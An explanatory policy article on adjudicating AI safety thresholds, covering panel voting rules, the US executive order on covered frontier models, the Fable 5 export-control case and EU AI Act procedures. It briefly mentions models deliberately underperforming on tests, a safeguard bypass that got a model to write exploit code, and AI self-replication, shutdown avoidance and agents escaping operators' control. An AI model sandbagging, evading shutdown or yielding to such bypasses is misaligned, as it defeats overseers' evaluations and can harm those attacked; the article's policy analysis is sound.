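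A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single expert. If a model deliberately underperforms in its tests, each expert who relies on the results might be right only 40% of the time. A majority vote among five such experts, judging independently, would be right only 32% of the time.

### The voting rule chooses the errors

These figures count all mistakes equally, but a miss and a false alarm have different consequences. Suppose two judges each catch 80% of the models that have crossed a threshold and raise a false alarm for 10% of those that haven't, and that their errors are again independent.

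If either judge can trigger a ruling of "reached", the pair misses a crossing only when both judges miss it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They catch the other 96%, but their false-alarm rate is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If both must agree that the level has been reached, they catch only 64% of crossings (0.8 × 0.8), and the false-alarm rate falls to 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

We can use the losses from the earlier example to work out which rule the public and the developer would each prefer. A false alarm is a loss of 1 unit for both, while a miss is a loss of 9 for the public and 1 for the developer. Suppose that before the judges look at the model, there is a 30% chance that it has crossed the threshold. If either judge can trigger the ruling, the public's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.04 × 9 + 0.7 × 0.19 × 1 = 0.241.

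| Rule | Crossings caught | False alarms | Expected cost to the public | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge can trigger | 96% | 19% | 0.241 | 0.145 |
| One judge alone | 80% | 10% | 0.610 | 0.130 |
| Both must agree | 64% | 1% | 0.979 | 0.115 |

The public does best when either judge can trigger the ruling, and the developer does best when both must agree. So a developer can let outsiders choose every panel member and still bias the results in its favor by insisting on unanimity.

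A larger panel can reduce both missed crossings and false alarms. With five independent judges of the same quality, a simple majority would catch 94% of crossings, with false alarms under 1%. Requiring only two votes out of five would catch 99%, with false alarms at 8%. Correlation between members' judgements would shrink these gains, as it did above.

OpenAI's October 2025 deal required OpenAI and the panel to agree, which made a false alarm less likely and a miss more likely. For a safety threshold, the public would usually want the reverse, with either the developer or the panel able to rule that a model has reached it.

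### Choosing the experts

In many commercial arbitrations, each side appoints one member and those two choose a chair. If the two appointees vote for whoever appointed them, the chair decides every case alone. Three independent members who are each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority 78% of the time, but a panel whose chair decides alone would be right only 70% of the time if the chair is equally accurate. In a dispute over a safety threshold, the developer can appoint a member, but the public has no appointee unless a government or another public body chooses one on its behalf.

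The choice of experts matters more when they disagree widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports an eight-week discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a gap that the discussion had barely narrowed. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause some very bad outcome within a thousand years were much closer, at about 40% and 30%, so the groups seemed to disagree more about timing than about whether AI could be dangerous.

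The institute recruited people because they disagreed and asked them about the distant future, so experts judging whether a model can now break into a hardened computer system should agree more often. But one of the questions that most affected the two groups' views was whether an evaluator such as METR would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. People who start with such different views may need different amounts of evidence before accepting such a finding. A panel drawn mostly from one group might therefore give a different verdict from one drawn mostly from the other.

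Established methods can reduce this problem. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates and reasons privately, see the group's answers without names, and then revise their own. This stops a famous or forceful member from swaying the others at the start, though experts may still drift towards the average without good reason. Another method gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. A panel judging AI models could practise on older models, using only the test results available before release, and compare its rulings with what users later found the models could do.

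Conflicts of interest would be harder to remove. Few people can test frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer, own its shares or take its research money. American drug advisory committees have a similar problem. Excluding everyone with such a tie could leave a panel that is independent but can't tell a good test from a bad one. Recruiting members from outside AI would partly solve this. Labour economists could help decide whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work, and security staff at banks or hospitals could judge whether a target was well defended.

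### Agreeing on the facts but not the words

Experts can accept the same test results and still disagree because they read the threshold differently. In the 2019 definition, "most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. It could also include or exclude physical work, so a system that does office work superbly but can't lay bricks might be AGI on one reading and not on another. Condorcet's argument assumes there is a correct answer that each member is more likely than not to find, so it doesn't help when the threshold is ambiguous and the majority is choosing what it means.

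Voting can also produce contradictory results when a threshold has several conditions. The 2019 definition requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans. Suppose three members vote as follows:

| Member | Highly autonomous? | Outperforms humans? | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, a majority of the panel thinks the system meets it, yet a majority also thinks the system isn't AGI. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. The panel finds that the system is AGI if it votes on each condition separately, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. Neither method is obviously wrong, so the rules have to specify one before anyone knows which side it would help.

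A panel could avoid some of these problems by publishing its reading of the threshold before it sees the evidence. If the members can't agree on what the threshold means, they should send the question back to whoever wrote it. Otherwise the panel ends up setting the threshold as well as ruling on the model, and setting a threshold calls for a different kind of authority.

### What would the panel see?

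A contract can give a panel technical access that most outside evaluators lack. It can require the developer to hand over models and records, and it can allow the panel to assume the worst about anything the developer withholds. OpenAI and Microsoft published no such terms, but in a dispute between them, OpenAI would still have wanted to show the panel its strongest evidence. Microsoft, which Nolan says kept access to many of OpenAI's research methods, would have known enough to point out the weaknesses in that evidence.

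Disputes over whether a model has reached a safety threshold rarely have two well-informed sides. The developer usually wants a ruling of "not reached", and nobody on the other side has seen its records. The closest thing to an exception was METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the research threshold. In that dispute, a panel could have read both sides' unredacted arguments and questioned the people who wrote them.

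The panel would also have had to work quickly. METR's review had taken months, and companies would need more time to choose a panel, check its members for conflicts and agree on its rules. A standing panel, like the scientific panel that advises regulators under the EU's AI Act, would allow that work to be done in advance. Its members would still need to start reading while the developer was testing the model, before either side had settled on an answer.

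## What happens when a government agency decides?

A standing panel would need full-time testers, secure computers and access to models before their release. Two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already have some of these. Both test frontier models and report what they find, but neither can make a ruling that a developer has to obey.

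In June 2026 the American government went further with an executive order that gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, a central role in deciding what counts as a "covered frontier model". Ten days later, before the new process was ready, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

### Testing by agreement

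Both institutes began in November 2023 as AI Safety Institutes, and both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one is part of the government's science and technology department. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

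The two institutes' technical access depends on what each developer agrees to. Developers have given both of them models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off so that testers could measure the underlying ability. Neither institute can block a release or force a developer to hand over a model.

The UK institute's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, shows what such testing can establish. The testers set the model a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, ending in full control of it. It was the first model to complete every step, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate (the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60%). But an attacker can keep trying, and at 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time.

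The result showed that the model could carry out a long attack by itself, but not that it could do so against a well-defended company. The simulated network had no defenders responding to the intrusion, a limit the institute acknowledged. An adjudicator applying OpenAI's Critical threshold, which refers to "hardened" systems, would have needed more evidence on this point. Anthropic, which built the model, has no threshold for cyberattack in its policy, so the result didn't lead to a formal ruling there either. Anthropic had voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners.

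CAISI has become less able to publish findings like this. De Mooy writes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public assessments of models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November CAISI had no permanent head and was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could mute findings that embarrass the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

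CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

### What the executive order provides

The main provisions of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, work like this:

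1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the development of a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack.
2. The agencies set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and the Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and the two sides choose those partners together.
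4. Nothing in these provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the order gives nobody a right to enforce in court.

The second provision is ambiguous, but the third suggests that the Director also rules on each model, because someone has to answer a developer who asks and the order names no other official to do so. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, also reads the order as giving the Director the final decision on each model.

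A ruling of "covered" leads only to a closer look at the model. The order doesn't specify what the government should do if it finds something alarming during the 30 days, and it sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. Since a false alarm would do little harm under these terms, the Director could reasonably call a model covered on fairly weak evidence.

The government gets access to covered models, but it needs evidence about a model before it can decide whether that model is covered. The developer would have to hand the model over earlier than the access provision requires or supply its own test results, which would mean the company produces the evidence used to judge its own model.

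The administration seems to have hesitated over how much to ask. In May, Trump had walked away from a draft with a 90-day window, and an early unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

### The Fable 5 case

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

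Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter", which notifies a company that a particular export needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

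The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The dispute was about safeguards, specifically whether an ordinary user of Fable 5 could use the underlying model's cyber capability. There was little dispute that this capability had reached a high level. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

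How capable a model is and how well its safeguards work are questions that need different evidence, and their answers stay valid for different lengths of time. A model's ability changes when its developer retrains it or somebody builds better tools around it. How well its safeguards work can change in an afternoon, when somebody finds a bypass or the developer closes one. A classified benchmark like the one in the June order measures ability, so even a finished version would not have settled whether Fable 5 was safe to sell.

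Anthropic argued that the bypass gave users nothing new. It tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that several could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The company concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, which its safeguards blocked as a margin for error.

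If those tests were sound, they are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were harmless. They are weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have made possible, since a few outputs can't show everything a technique can do. Anthropic also had the most to gain from this conclusion.

The government's case is much harder to assess because outsiders could read almost nothing of its reasoning, though they could read Anthropic's account of its tests. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That complaint is about the company's conduct and could be justified even if the bypass was minor. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.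 The government had not published the directive either, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Relying on export law also led to a remedy that didn't fit the danger. Export controls apply to foreigners, but a bypass is just as useful to an American criminal. A better-aimed measure would have restricted the risky uses for everyone and left the model available for other uses. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export law as unprecedented and questions whether it lets the government decide who may use an AI system. That question would be for the courts to settle.

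Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency halt. But this is the company's report of the agency's opinion, and CAISI was no longer publishing its own.

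The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire. CAISI, which is part of that department, had supplied evidence, and Lutnick, as Secretary, had made the decision. His use of "approve" is notable because an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any intention of requiring approval.

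The letter came three days after release, which shows how quickly a government can act. The need for speed may justify imposing a restriction before the evidence is in, but keeping it should depend on what testing finds. Checking whether other models could produce the same outputs would probably have taken days, but the controls lasted for 18. Customers of both models lost service without warning because of a report about one of them.

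### A severity scale for bypasses

The two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a bypass was. Once Fable 5 was back, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gets past its safeguards. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

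| Axis | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | The output matches an expert's or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | It works widely; if it works on only one flaw, it scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill does an attack still take? | The model does most of the work |
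| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the technique? | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can't lower this level, but they can raise it if the total understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon. A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been.

Capability gain depends on the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same behaviour today would score 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

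Anthropic said of the Fable 5 bypass that weaker models could do everything in the report. If so, the capability gain would presumably score 0 and the bypass would be rated CJS-0. Anthropic had helped write this scale, which made its own best argument decisive. The argument is still reasonable, because shutting off one model protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help from a dozen others.

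Measuring jailbreaks against available tools means the baseline rises as developers release stronger models, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker the same practical help will score lower next year than this year. If every developer reasoned that its rivals' models were just as helpful, the scale could rate each jailbreak as minor while attackers as a group became much more capable. An adjudicator could reduce this problem by also scoring each jailbreak against the tools available on a fixed date, much as OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021.

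The scale would also not specify whose score counts. A developer and an agency could use the same four axes and still disagree about what "existing tools" can do, especially if the agency's knowledge of those tools is classified.

### A request instead of an order

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had done so at the government's request, and Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

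The June order does not provide for the kind of delay the government requested for GPT-5.6. It gives the government access before a developer shares a covered model with trusted partners, but GPT-5.6 had already reached its partners, and the request delayed its release to everyone else. The delay was short, at twelve days, and limited launches are an ordinary precaution. The government has not said publicly whether it considered GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model.

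The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer and that the result is, in effect, a licensing system. No direct evidence shows that OpenAI complied because of this threat, and the company described the request as part of its continuing work with the government. But OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its newest product for two weeks, so it knew that refusing might have similar consequences. De Mooy points out that nobody defined when the review of GPT-5.6 began, what could extend it or what would happen when time ran out.

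### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The order had called for developers to help design the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies had read it by September but most open-source developers had not. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

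Secret rules of this kind favour established companies even if officials apply them evenly. A company that knows the threshold can plan its training, tests and launch dates around a review. A smaller rival may promise a model to customers before learning that the rules cover it. The uncertainty is worse for developers that let anyone download their models, because they can't recall a model after release.

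It is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner raises. If it does, the UK institute could be cut off from the American models that make up most of its work, and the public would lose one of the few government testers that still report their results.

The government doesn't appear to have published any determination by the NSA Director under the framework, so outsiders can't tell how many there have been, if any. Agencies have continued to publish advice. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' control, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A White House task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend a wider federal response.

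### What an agency can know

The best argument for letting an agency decide is that it has information others aren't allowed to see. Judging whether a model could break into hardened systems requires knowing how those systems are defended, which flaws hostile states already exploit and how often such attacks succeed. The NSA has some of this information. A developer or outside evaluator mostly has to guess, or build a simulation like the one in the UK institute's test.

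Agencies also have public authority, and they don't sell the models. They answer, at least indirectly, to elected politicians and act on behalf of the people a cyberattack would harm.

All three advantages were visible in December, when the task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A company could hardly have offered that reassurance about its own discoveries. But people who rely on encryption have to trust the government's assessment unless they can examine the reasons for it.

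A government agency may also have a stake in the decision, even though it has nothing to sell. The order's stated policy is to avoid "overly burdensome regulation" and strengthen American dominance in AI, so officials may be reluctant to restrain a leading American model. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and may want an especially capable model for its own use. An intelligence agency could therefore care more about getting early access to a dangerous model than about limiting its availability.

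### What should stay secret

Hickok, who criticises the order, also gives the main reason for classifying the benchmark. If adversaries could study it, they might work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Developers could also train their models to pass published tests, or to fail them.

These reasons justify hiding test questions and technical findings, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding which abilities count, the time limit or the number of models reviewed. De Mooy accepts review before release and some secrecy, but wants the government to publish yearly statistics and give prompt notice when a review ends in a restriction. She also proposes a short list of possible outcomes, such as release with conditions or a fixed-length delay, with written reasons for each and an appeal to another authority.

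Under one risky rule in her plan, a model could be released by default when the review period ends. This would prevent officials from delaying a release indefinitely, but it would also allow the release of a model with inconclusive results. A developer could then improve its chances by answering questions slowly. To prevent stalling, the review period would have to pause whenever the government was waiting for the developer.

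Secrecy also makes it less likely that anyone will discover a mistake. The earlier comparison with credit ratings suggested that concern for its reputation makes an evaluator careful only when people are likely to discover its mistakes. If the NSA decides that a model isn't covered and the model later helps with a serious attack, the public may never learn that the agency had evaluated it. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on Congress's behalf.

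### Political leverage

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it was already suing the administration because the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware, warned that government influence over early access could allow "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration".

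There is no public proof that the export controls were retaliation. The Center for American Progress, which is strongly critical of Trump, concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The restraint on GPT-5.6 is some evidence that the government was being cautious more generally, though it only made a request to OpenAI, whereas it gave Anthropic an order.

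The formula for an adjudicator's cut-off helps explain why such bias is hard to detect. In the first example, the public loses 1 from a false alarm and 9 from a miss, so the cut-off is 0.1. Suppose officials would lose an extra 3 by restraining a company they like and gain 0.5 by restraining one they dislike. Three companies have models with the same evidence against them, and p is 0.2 for each.

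| The company is | Extra loss to officials from ruling "reached" | Cut-off | Ruling at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of no political interest | 0 | 0.1 | Reached |
| In favour | 3 | 0.4 | Not reached |
| Out of favour | −0.5 | 0.05 | Reached |

The public would want the ruling against the company the government dislikes, and anyone who investigated that case alone would find it justified. The bias shows only in the treatment of the favoured company, whose model went on sale. To detect it, a critic would need to compare rulings, including those that led to no action, but the government publishes none of them.

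Officials also gain leverage by choosing which trusted partners get early access. De Mooy reports that around 100 organisations had early access in August, with no published criteria for selecting them. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which an administration gives one political party a powerful model before an election and withholds it from the other. Nothing in the order's text would prevent this.

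### Separating the tester from the judge

Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects mainly to the NSA Director both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because no outside expert is then in a position to catch a mistake. The article proposes two changes.

The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, to carry out independent assessments. These centres work for government sponsors under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They also have secure buildings and specialists with security clearances. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services that an independent assessor has checked. NIST would publish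 criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

This would provide assessors with both the clearance to see classified threats and the independence to judge a developer. Most outside evaluators lack one or the other. It would do less to make assessors independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay them. The NSA Director could also still set the threshold and overrule an assessment. The proposal would work better if disagreements between an assessor and the Director automatically went to an inspector general or a congressional committee, so that at least somebody outside the department would know about them.

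OpenAI has suggested strengthening CAISI instead, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reports. CAISI clearly needs more resources. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture, 20 times CAISI's allocation. Anthropic has also promised staff and a large amount of computing power to help the government test its models. That is generous, but the government would then rely partly on resources from the company it is examining.

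CAISI would have some advantages over the NSA as an adjudicator. It is a civilian body that doesn't conduct espionage, and its mandate is for unclassified work, so it could explain most of its findings in public. With more money, it could run longer tests and rely less on developers. But more money wouldn't have made it publish its view of Fable 5's safeguards in June, or protected a director from dismissal within days of being hired. For that, CAISI would need a legal right to publish and a head with a fixed term.

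Despite its experience in June, Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An executive order alone can't create such a process, because it can't give agencies powers that Congress hasn't granted them.

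## How do laws in Europe and the US states assign the decision?

The European Union already has a statute of roughly the kind Anthropic asked for. Under its AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether a model poses "systemic risk", acting through a department called the AI Office. The Act also sets how soon a developer must notify the Commission and what it can argue in its defence. The US states that have legislated have gone less far, and mostly require developers to publish their own rules and follow them.

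### How a model gets the European label

Under *Article 51* of the Act (European Commission consolidated text), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Testing every new model against that definition would be slow, so the Act presumes that a model meets it if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

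A developer whose model gets the label must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attackers, but may still put it on the market. Wrongly labeling a model therefore does much less harm than it would under a rule that banned labeled models.

Suppose a developer plans a model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and 10 trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or part of one. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

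6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵

That is three times the threshold, but the developer expects a mediocre model and wants to avoid the label. Article 52 sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply it. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

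1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the line or learning that it will. It should estimate its computing before the main training run begins, so if it settles on this plan on 1 March, it has until 15 March. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures (3.0 × 10²⁵) and the method behind it.
2. Any rebuttal goes in with the notice. At that point the model may not exist, so the developer would have to argue from forecasts, for example by projecting benchmark scores from smaller models. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the data and the tools the model will use.
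3. The Commission asks whether the arguments are well supported and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It takes into account how far the model exceeds the line, so a factor of three counts against this developer. Before rejecting the arguments, it has to send a draft decision, hear the developer's response and give it access to the file. It gives reasons whichever way it decides.
4. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the label stands, and the developer's duties date from the moment the model met the condition. With training at a steady pace over 90 days, that would be about day 30. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer.

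Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's answer. The developer has to comply while it waits, so it gains nothing by prolonging the argument. But if the Commission is slow, the developer could spend a long time meeting obligations that may not apply to it.

A developer can't rebut the presumption by promising good safeguards, because the guidelines treat safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk, not as evidence that the model doesn't pose one. This avoids the confusion in the Fable 5 case, where a dispute about safeguards led to restrictions on the underlying model. A forecast that the model will trail the leaders by a wide margin on nearly every test might persuade the Commission. If the model would match them in programming and trail only elsewhere, it would be hard to argue that the presumption is manifestly wrong.

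Even after the Commission decides in a developer's favor, the developer has to notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the information was misleading or seriously incomplete.

### Who has to prove what

| Stage | Who has to show what | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer: how much computing it used or will use | Two weeks |
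| Rebuttal | The developer: that the presumption is manifestly doubtful for this model | With the notification |
| Alert | The scientific panel: reasons to suspect a risk or an unlabelled model | None |
| Designation below the line | The Commission: capabilities or impact equivalent to the most advanced models | None; duties begin when the developer is told |
| Reassessment of a designation | The developer: objective, detailed and new reasons | At least six months after the designation, and six more after each refusal |

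The last row wouldn't help the developer in the example. Article 52 offers reassessment only to models that the Commission has designated under the Act's criteria, and the developer's model got its label from the presumption. If the Commission rejected the rebuttal, the developer would have to go to court.

The burden of proof shifts from the Commission to the developer when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. If two models have the same inconclusive test results, one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations keeps the label because its developer can't disprove the presumption, while one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ avoids it because the Commission can't show equivalence. If a developer crosses the threshold without reporting it, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company.

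*Annex XIII* lists the criteria for designating a model below the threshold. (The copy cited here is from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.) The criteria include the model's size, data, benchmark results and autonomy, but also its number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model could therefore be designated partly for its popularity, which is unrelated to its capability level.

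### The scientific panel

The Act created a panel of independent experts to help the Commission spot dangerous models. The panel now has 60 members, according to the Commission. They serve renewable two-year terms and declare their interests. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the label. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to.

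An alert requires only a suspicion that a model is dangerous, but the Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60. A false alert would do little harm because an alert only opens an inquiry, so by the earlier arithmetic on voting rules, far fewer votes should probably be enough. The majority rule may protect the panel's credibility, and members can presumably still raise their concerns informally.

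The panel is more independent of developers than most bodies in this field are, but it is less independent of evaluators and the AI Office because qualified people are scarce. Its members include Miles Brundage, who promotes frontier audits, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, one of the organisations now working inside OpenAI. Another member, Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

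### Access by law

The Commission can demand access to a model, whereas outside evaluators need the developer's consent. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which have been in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for everything an employee may see, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. When it chooses experts, it must consider their contracts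 with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, so Apollo's agreement with OpenAI would count against choosing Hobbhahn to evaluate a model.

The regulation also lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission first finds an apparent breach of the Act. In ordinary proceedings that could end in a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission can use these powers only in response to an infringement, so a developer that had done everything the Act requires could presumably sell an extremely capable model.

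### What counting operations gains and loses

The main advantage of using computing power as the measure is that the developer knows the figure before the model exists, when no capability test can be run. The figure is also fairly certain. If the estimate in the example were wrong by 30% in either direction, the true total would be between 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.9 × 10²⁵, and the model would still exceed the line. The arithmetic could be disputed only for models close to 10²⁵. A model also can't hide the computing used to train it by deliberately underperforming in tests, though its developer could report a false total.

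Counting operations can misclassify a model. The European Commission gives an example involving a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, which it uses to identify general-purpose models. Training a model only to turn speech into text might take 10²⁴ operations, ten times that threshold, yet the model isn't general-purpose because it can do only one thing.

The presumption can err in both directions, and both errors become more likely over time. "High-impact" refers to whichever models are most advanced at the moment, while the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. As leading developers train ever larger models, more and more of the models above the threshold will be ordinary ones, so the developer in the example would have a stronger case every year.

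The threshold can miss capable models that fall below it. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ next year, and the presumption would no longer cover it because it applies only above 10²⁵. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would first have to find it and then bear the burden of proof.

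These errors are tolerable because the consequence is only that a well-resourced company does testing and reporting its model didn't need. Using the same figure to decide whether a model may go on sale would be much harder to justify.

### The code of practice leaves the next ruling to developers

The systemic-risk label is separate from the capability thresholds described in earlier sections. A model can have the label without being High or Critical under OpenAI's framework, because the label only means that its developer must look for serious dangers. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, describes how to do this. A company that signs the code's safety chapter defines tiers of risk, largely by what a model can do, and sets criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company then applies those criteria to its own model.

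Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Companies that haven't signed must explain how else they will comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

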